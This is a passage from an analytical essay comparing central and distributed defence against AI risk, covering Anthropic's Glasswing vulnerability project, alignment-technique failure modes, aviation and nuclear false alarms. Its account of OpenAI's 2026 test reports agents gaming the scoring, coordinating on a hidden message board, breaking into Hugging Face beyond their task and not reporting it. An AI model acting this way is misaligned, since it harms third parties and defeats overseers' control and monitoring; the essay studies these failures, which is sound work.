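In its May update on the project, Anthropic explained why so few flaws had patches. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check that it is new and write a report, and then a maintainer has to design the patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses that scanned their own code with a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they did not have to wait for a volunteer.

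Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has followed the project closely and thinks it has gone badly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public list. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that figure in the trade press. The gap between 217 and 629 may come partly from Anthropic's practice of withholding details until a disclosure period ends, but nobody outside the company can check this.

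The flaws were also less serious than Claude's ratings implied. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws.

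VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be this low if giving defenders a head start had worked, because Anthropic normally keeps a flaw's details secret until users have had time to install a patch.

### Outsiders with access

Members of a private online chat group outside the chosen organisations had been using Mythos Preview through a contractor's access since 7 April, the day it was announced. Bloomberg broke the story, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that the group had not used the model for attacks. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did*, the group used it to build simple websites. CISA, the US agency responsible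 for protecting critical infrastructure, had no access at that point.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no evidence that its own systems were affected. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. A group that meant harm would have had no reason to tell a journalist, and it would have had the capability before nearly all defenders did.

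David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. He also guessed that China already had the model. As with the ten laboratories that each held a copy of one dangerous model, a single lapse was enough to expose it. Each organisation that Anthropic added could repair more software, but it also gave outsiders another way to reach the model.

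### When others caught up

OpenAI's comparable model, GPT-5.5, was on general sale within weeks. On 9 June, 63 days after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had recently considered all existing safeguards insufficient. Fable 5 came with new safeguards that block requests for help with hacking, and Anthropic acknowledged that people could misuse the model without them. Anthropic runs the model on its own computers, so it can also withdraw it, and it did suspend access for a time.

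Neither safeguards nor withdrawal is reliable once anyone can download a model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because the closed models that the open ones matched were all released before the April jump.

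The UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities (2026), a joint British and American evaluation from July, supports the warning. It tested a new Chinese model shortly before the developer released the weights. According to the news site TechInformed, Kimi K3 could not run an attacker's code in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the best comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. The capability available without restrictions was therefore still well behind that of the best models more than three months after Glasswing began.

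Attackers may not need the best model, though. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models were already extremely useful for various kinds of attack. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the freely available DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

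By November, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) referred to a recent run of outages and cyberattacks in the US and elsewhere as something readers already knew about. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop. The attackers had used automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

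Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, at least seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

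The Japanese figure counts reports of breaches, not the harm they caused. AI's role in those breaches is mostly inferred, because victims can see what an intruder did more easily than which tools the intruder used. The evidence for any link to Mythos Preview is weaker still. Anthropic had feared that attackers would exploit large numbers of previously unknown flaws, whereas the British account describes familiar attacks and cheap models. AI seems to have helped attackers more by doing work for them than by providing exceptional skill. The organisations that suffered most were probably those once protected by a shortage of attackers.

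The official accounts describe many separate breaches rather than all defenders failing at once. On this evidence, distributed defence failed much more often than before, but each failure was still limited.

### Why a jump reaches every defender

Ten hospitals with different software, suppliers and staff can still all have prepared for the same attackers. Each bought protection good enough for the attacks of the time, because stronger protection costs more and brings no visible benefit until attackers improve. In the terms used for Fukushima, the new capability is the root cause and the shared level of preparation is the coupling factor.

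Suppose we score ten hospitals by the skill an attacker needs to get in, and the scores are 51, 53, 55 and so on up to 69. If attackers improve from 50 to 54, they can breach two hospitals, and the other eight can learn from those breaches. If attackers go from 50 to 70 in one step, they can breach all ten, even if no two hospitals use the same product. Records from the years when attackers were at 50 would show no breaches, and so no sign that the hospitals could all fail together.

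Somebody still has to break into each vulnerable hospital, so having few attackers limits the damage. In 2017 self-spreading programs removed that limit, and AI agents could do so again.

A defence that does not depend on the attacker's skill can help a great deal against a capability jump, while buying from a different supplier helps little. Mozilla had earlier changed Firefox's design to rule out a whole class of attack instead of fixing each instance. When its engineers read the logs from their AI searches, they found many attempts at this kind of attack, which the design had stopped.

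Defenders who adopt AI in a hurry may also create new coupling factors. Matthews reports that Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Many of the flaws were still unfixed in late November.

### Seven alignment techniques

A capability jump could also defeat several methods of making AI systems themselves safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven alignment techniques, which are ways of getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. They asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions:

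- developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety;
- AI capability becomes extreme or grows in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

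| Technique | How it works | Does extreme or sudden progress defeat it? | Conditions that defeat it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | Yes | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers against written principles | Yes | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Yes | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Yes | 5, and 1 unclear |
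| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model | No | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not act | Unclear | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs | No | 2 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to a large jump in capability. Developers use one generation of model to help train the next, and after such a jump the older model may be too weak to detect the newer one's mistakes. Human feedback and debate fail when a model is so far beyond people that they can no longer judge it, even if it got there gradually. Slower progress would protect the first two methods but only postpone the failure of human feedback and debate.

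Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation need the fewest resources of the seven techniques, but all three fail under the same five conditions. Combining them therefore gives much less protection than the number of layers suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, the dangerous carry-over to new situations, so Dung and Mai recommend research into combining them. Six of the seven techniques fail under that condition, which makes it an even broader common cause of failure than a capability jump.

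Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning about the techniques, not by running experiments, and they call them exploratory. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible. Some entries in the paper's table are also doubtful. For example, the table shows iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai concede in the text that it may be prone to both.

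### What a delay is worth

A simple model shows what defenders gain when a central body holds back a capability for a while. Suppose that they can look for the flaws a new AI model would expose, and that they patch half of the remaining ones every 30 days. After *t* days, the share still open is

(1/2)<sup>*t*/30</sup>

If attackers gain the capability immediately, 100% of the flaws are open to them. If the restriction holds for 90 days, 12.5% are open, and if it holds for 180 days, 1.6% are.

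The 30 days is an assumption, and Anthropic's figures for open-source software suggest a much slower pace. On 22 May, 1,499 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no patch. Maintainers patched another 532 flaws over the next 164 days. Even if all 532 had been among the 1,499, 967 of those would have remained unpatched, and at that rate it takes about 260 days to patch half. The real pace may be somewhat faster, because Anthropic misses some patches and some of its reports were mistaken. It may also be slower, because some of the 532 patches must have been for flaws Anthropic reported after 22 May.

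| Delay before attackers gain the capability | Still open, if defenders patch half every 30 days | Still open, if defenders patch half every 260 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 90 days | 12.5% | 79% |
| 180 days | 1.6% | 62% |
| 365 days | 0.02% | 38% |

In practice both paces occur together, since Mozilla patches quickly and many volunteers cannot. If half of all flaws are in quickly patched software and half in slowly patched software, about 32% are still open after 180 days, nearly all of them in the slow half. Once a patch is published, organisations take months to install it, as Healey's figures showed.

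An attacker who needs only one flaw loses less from the delay than these percentages suggest. Suppose an organisation has 20 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and defenders patch them independently with a half-life of 30 days. The chance that at least one is still open is 93% after 90 days and 27% after 180.

For the delay to help, the people who write and install patches must also be told about the flaws. If the holder keeps its findings secret, as the NSA did with its Windows flaw, the share of flaws still open stays at 100% for as long as the secret lasts. Anyone who gains access on the first day, as the chat group did, faces no delay.

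Anthropic plans to speed up patching by cutting the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The software industry usually allows 90 days, which made more sense when an outsider was unlikely to find the same flaw in that time. The shorter deadline will put pressure on maintainers, but it will also make flaws public before slower maintainers can fix them.

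### Can defence keep pace?

Scher and colleagues (2025), who propose a global halt on the development of superintelligence, hold that offence may outpace defence for a time and that some technology will prove impossible to defend against. In the delay model, such a technology is like a set of flaws that nobody can patch, so 100% of them are still open after any delay. A temporary restriction would therefore only postpone the harm, and only a lasting one would prevent it.

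Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) are more hopeful in a newer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that defenders have adapted to superhuman tools before. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing. They argue that restricting AI models gains a few months at most, because the techniques are well known and open models follow close behind, and that governments would need ever more intrusive powers to keep even that lead. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into helping defenders.

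Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent is encouraging but only loosely comparable. The older tools mostly found places where a program might break, and a skilled person then had to turn the discovery into an attack. Mythos Preview could find flaws, turn them into attacks, and link several flaws into a longer attack. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition will not be smooth by default. They note that 15-year-olds brought down leading websites in the early years of the internet, and they expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

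The value of a few months' delay depends on how fast defenders patch. At the 30-day pace, they close seven-eighths of the openings during a three-month restriction, which would justify considerable effort. At the 260-day pace, they close about a fifth. The evidence from 2026 puts Firefox near the 30-day pace and much open-source software near the 260-day pace, so the same restriction was probably valuable for some defenders and nearly useless for others.

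In the model, patching twice as fast reduces the share of open flaws by the same amount as doubling the delay. Doubling the delay would have required Anthropic's competitors, including those that publish their models' weights, to wait too. Faster patching mainly requires more people to check reports, write fixes and install them. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Seven months later, it had a list of nearly 38,000 possible flaws and too few people to deal with them.

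## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: many copies of one model

An organisation short of people can run a thousand copies of an AI model instead. Their reliability depends on whether they behave like separate workers or like one worker repeated a thousand times. The best evidence on this comes from a test that went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

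### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale, and the other was an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task, and intended to isolate them from each other and from the internet. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof.

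Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some began leaving notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the resulting message board by 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

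According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data, part of which ended up in public datasets. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

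Hugging Face noticed the attack first, cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. It also replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company linked it to the break-in a day later, when it exchanged information with Hugging Face. Luck probably limited the damage, because many of the agents, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR does not know.

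METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and assumed that a second check would reject any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. OpenAI's account differs mostly in emphasis, giving more weight to the search for ready-made solutions. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. METR used AI to classify the agents and did not check the results closely.

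### Shared cause and spread

Copies of a model can fail together in two ways. The first is through a *shared cause*. Because the copies have the same weights and training, a situation that leads one astray tends to lead the others astray, even if they never communicate. The second is through *spread*, which resembles contagion between banks. If the copies can communicate, one copy's choice can also change what the others do.

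The two routes have different effects on the average number of failures. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding to attack somebody, and that with spread, a single attacker draws in 90% of the group:

| | Chance of any attack | Average number of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 70% | 1.2 |
| Shared cause, so that all attack or none do | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| Independent starts, then spread | 70% | about 750 |

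A shared cause makes failures happen together without changing the average number of failures, as it did for the ten hospitals. When an attack spreads from one agent to another, the average rises, because agents that would never have started an attack join one.

The clearest sign of a shared cause is that new agents recreated the message board after the old one was erased. Agents in earlier runs had been leaving each other notes since May, and OpenAI erased these when it replaced the package store on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the new agents had set up two boards. The agent that started the second did not know about the first. The new agents could not read the old messages, but they may have learned the habit in training. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for communicating through improvised channels, and that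 the more serious forms of both became more common as training went on. The research model had also been in training while an earlier board existed.

Shared weights alone were not enough to make agents use the board, since most of the tens of thousands of agents never did. Task difficulty mattered a great deal, as the 198 tasks (out of the test's 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI allowed them to work for longer.

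The attack's spread from agent to agent best explains its size. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved when one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. After another agent posted instructions, the share rose above 90% within hours. Some agents' written reasoning shows this influence. One agent stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Another noted that the attack was out of scope but its peers were doing it. Agents could also restrain one another. One asked the others whether it should email the owner of a dataset to request access, using email credentials from a computer the agents had broken into. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea.

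The evidence suggests that shared training made agents likely to cheat when they were stuck, and that communication then turned a few agents' discoveries into an attack by hundreds. The two routes also reinforce each other, because copies that read the same message tend to draw the same conclusion from it, while a more varied group might have split. But METR studied only agents that had used the board, so its data cannot show how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

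A failure can spread between different models, even without live contact. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. This model came from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, but its later training was separate.

Any of the 1,200 agents could have reported the attack. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some agents refused to join the attack but did not report it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be about six in a million. Either the chance was far below 1% for every copy, or something the copies shared kept them silent. Several agents reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they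 had nobody to tell.

### Christiano and Hubinger on correlated failure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a correlated failure of AI systems could become irreversible. In this scenario, companies, hospitals, courts and armies gradually hand over work to systems that nobody fully understands. Some of these systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well as long as that is the best way to get it. People fix the small failures they notice but grow more dependent on the systems, until they could no longer recover if many failed at once. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes some systems to fail. Their failures push other systems into conditions they were not trained for, where the influence-seeking ones have more to gain by taking control than by cooperating.

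One reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police each other. The reader added that all the world's leaders could in theory launch coups on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Another reader replied that in China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power without strong coordination. The agents' failures in the July incident were correlated, as Christiano feared, but nobody depended on those agents to keep a hospital or a power grid running, so OpenAI could switch them off.

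Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar. Training a model costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies. Most other organisations will buy or license that model. Rivals will copy methods that have already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each model to help build the next, so its faults may carry over. Hubinger concluded that AI systems would be either nearly all trustworthy or nearly all untrustworthy. If they were secretly hostile, they could easily coordinate and wait, so people would probably get no early warning.

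The agents of July 2026 did coordinate easily, though not especially well. They ignored one another's requests to pause, interfered with one another's work, and in one case an agent impersonated another by accident. People also got a warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. That warning does not refute Hubinger, who was writing about systems that hide their aims from people, because METR found many attempts to fool the automated scoring but only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid human notice.

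### Can the same model behave differently?

A critic of Hubinger's argument replied that developers train one underlying model further on different data for different jobs, and that this later training may largely determine whether a system can be trusted. Instructions and tools also vary. After the incident, OpenAI reran the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public product, and found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

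This shows that the setting can matter a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that copies will differ. Every customer of the product gets the same standing instructions, which make the fleet safer but not more varied. If someone finds a way around them, it will probably work on every copy. Giving agents different roles and tools should produce more variety, although any fault in the shared weights remains. Nogueira and colleagues found that rewording the request hardly helped with programming errors.

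Many copies of one model are easier to correct than many different models. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, although on 29 July it found one more version still running. Nobody could have done that as quickly with a thousand separately built systems. Retraining a model also improves every copy its developer controls.

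But the owner has to notice the problem first, and OpenAI had missed several chances to do so. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to another board, but they advised that the test could continue. When the agents' activity crashed the package store on 4 July, the leaders handling the outage did not realise what the messages meant. Hugging Face, a separate defender with its own reasons to look, shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's alert, which is a point in favour of distributed defence. An owner also cannot correct every copy in one step when anyone can download the model's weights.

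### What changed afterwards

The most direct changes were to OpenAI's own research, where it paused part of its training to strengthen security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new controls against both spread between agents and the shared cause. To limit spread, stronger isolation makes it harder for agents to reach each other, and new training is meant to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Training agents to stop when a task is broken addresses the shared cause.

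OpenAI also now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made that calculation knowing what had happened, and the monitors may do less well against new kinds of misbehaviour.

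By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Publishing the cases helps other companies look for the same faults, but does not by itself restrain any agent. OpenAI made a clearer change in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests (Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The lawsuit may eventually make such failures more expensive, but it came too late to have caused these changes.

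Outsiders still know little about whether the new training works. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR argues for inquiries into both questions, which could take weeks or months.

### One model in both arrangements

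A licensing authority could use copies of one model to assess every new AI system, while a thousand hospitals use the same model to screen their email. A flaw in that model would then weaken both the authority's assessments and the hospitals' defences, which were supposed to limit the harm if the assessments failed.

METR's investigators were independent of OpenAI, but their investigation had a problem of this kind. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records they were reading. METR saw no specific case of lying but could not rule it out.

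An authority that uses several AI reviewers can easily reduce the spread of errors between them by keeping each reviewer from seeing the others' verdicts until it has given its own. This doesn't prevent errors that have a shared cause, so a different model, a conventional program or a person should do some of the checking. Changing supplier helps only partly, because models from different makers also share many errors. A central authority could at least require suppliers to disclose which model each product runs, since hospitals may be unable to find out that two email filters sold under different names use the same one.

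## Airliners and nuclear alerts: learning from frequent failures and from near misses

People have to find a shared weakness before they can remove it, and they usually find weaknesses when something fails. Frequent failures among separate defenders therefore provide regular lessons, while the operators of a central regime that almost never fails have little to study. If that regime's one failure is total, they learn about the weakness too late to fix it.

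Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 2,219 accidents since 1959, 645 of them fatal, and public reports explain the causes of many. By contrast, nuclear weapons have never started a war by accident, but there have been false alarms, which governments have often kept secret.

### How flying became safer

Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight. From 2018 to 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra described in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (MIT News, 2024). The risk has roughly halved every decade. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reports that fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025 (IATA, 2026).

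Figures for single years are less reliable. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024. IATA, which uses different definitions, counted eight, up from seven. By ICAO's count, deaths rose from 296 to 387 even though fatal accidents fell, because one crash killed 260 people.

Part of the credit belongs to a system the US set up after a crash in 1974. On 1 December that year, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) recounts that the crew told United, which warned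 its other pilots, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also heard about it. But nobody had a reliable way to warn other airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, also found that the FAA had not responded to long-standing concerns about such clearances.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to pass on warnings of this kind. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots are more willing to admit mistakes to a body that cannot punish them. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. People who report a mistake within ten days can avoid an FAA penalty if they meet certain conditions, including, according to NASA, a clean record over the previous five years.

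Analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, publish the most useful accounts and send urgent ones to whoever can fix the problem. By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

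It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from reporting, and NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents that reporting has prevented. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) attributes much of the improvement to technology. The newest generation of jets has 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the generation before. Airbus has an interest in that conclusion, since its aircraft make 79% of the newest generation's flights. But technology and learning are hard to separate, because engineers designed many of the new systems to prevent accidents that investigators had already explained. Terrain warnings, for example, help prevent crashes like that of Flight 514.

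Aviation also learns less thoroughly than its reputation suggests. According to IATA, governments completed only 63% of the accident reports required of them for 2019–2023. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate, they completed 19%. The former Soviet states completed the largest share, 81%, yet their accident rate is well above the world average, so completing reports is not enough to keep accident rates low.

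### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the US and Canada, falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Neither the warning satellites nor the radars showed any missiles, so officers cancelled the alert, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

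Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missile, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. This diversity was probably the most important safeguard. The rule that two officers must act together to launch a missile protects against a rogue officer, but does little if both believe the same false warning.

Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Press reports based on Pentagon briefings had wrongly said that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), based on declassified documents, also describes the Soviet reaction. Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the American reply called the Soviet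 message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

NORAD did investigate the alarm. Its review board was "similar in function to an aircraft accident investigation board", according to a 1980 report that the National Security Archive has published, but it reported to defence officials instead of the public. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, had already told the Air Force of serious problems with NORAD's new computers. The Air Force accepted the deficient system anyway, two months before the alarm.

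The next serious alarm came on 3 June 1980 and had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Engineers changed the program to detect a repeat, but the change did not immediately identify the error when it returned on 6 June, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

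In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) found that NORAD had been unable to see what it was sending to the other posts. Nobody had kept records of such computer errors before June 1980, although NORAD's staff thought two or three happened each year. Pilots had been reporting much smaller mishaps to NASA since 1976.

NORAD learned from the two alarms. It kept its fighters on the ground in June 1980, changed the format of its test messages and built a separate site for testing software. The GAO testified in 1985 that the repairs and management changes had cost over $16 million, and that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The US senators Hart and Goldwater thought the country had been nowhere near launching a nuclear war, because trained people had recognised the error. But the political scientist Scott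 Sagan argues that the same false alarm could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes instead of faults in their design of the system.

According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, the Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, three weeks after its forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty when the satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* says he doubted the warning because a real first strike would probably involve many more missiles, the satellites were not fully reliable, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported it as a false alarm. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch, and the program that should have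 filtered out such reflections had failed.

Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over his paperwork. He told RFE/RL that the faults had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. An officer who saw this would have had good reason to keep quiet about the next false alarm. The public heard nothing about Petrov's false alarm until the 1990s.

An American radar in Greenland gave a similar false warning of a missile attack in 1960, when it picked up echoes from the moon. Secrecy about a warning system's faults kept useful information from an enemy planning a surprise attack. But it also meant that each side had to discover for itself how natural events could look like missiles.

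### What a quiet record can prove

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing each year, and one year's result does not affect the next. The chance of *n* years without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is the solution of

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound.

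After 80 years without an accidental nuclear war, the upper bound on the risk is 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of such a war within the next 50 years would be 85%. The record also fits a rate of one in a million a year, so it doesn't show whether war was avoided through very safe nuclear control or through luck. The years were also not identical trials, since the risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in 1995.

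Now take 100 separate defenders who suffer five failures a year between them. After five years there are 25 failures to count. If the failures are independent, the typical error in a count is about its square root, here 5, so the estimated rate is accurate to within about 20%. But those five years are only five trials of whether something can disable all 100 defenders together:

| Record | Yearly failure rates that fit it |
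|---|---|
| One system, 80 years, no failure | 0 to 3.7% |
| 100 defenders, five years, 25 separate failures | About 3% to 7% for each defender |
| The same 100 defenders, no failure of all 100 together | 0 to 45% for a joint failure |

Distributed defence therefore provides good evidence about ordinary failures very quickly, but almost none about the joint failure that would do the most harm. Its defenders have to wait as long for that evidence as the operators of a central regime do.

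Testing before use is not enough for systems that must hardly ever fail. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered an engineer with no strong prior opinion about a system's failure rate. If the system runs for *t* hours without failing, the engineer should give it only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours. More generally, the chance of it lasting another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*).

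For the most critical functions of an airliner, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, and the jets in Boeing's count have flown about two billion since 1959. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as good design practice and experience with similar products, and concluded that it could not make up for so large a shortfall. The same difficulty applies to any claim that a new central regime will fail less than once in a thousand years, and there is no fleet of such regimes to test.

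### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that societies become safer mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. He contrasted *anticipation*, preventing dangers before they appear, with *resilience*, coping with them afterwards. He said that regulators who forbid an activity until someone proves it safe want "trial without error". Such proof is rarely available, because people discover many dangers only by trying things. A ban also prevents them from discovering benefits, some of which would have saved lives, and spending money on dangers that never arrive leaves less for dealing with actual ones.

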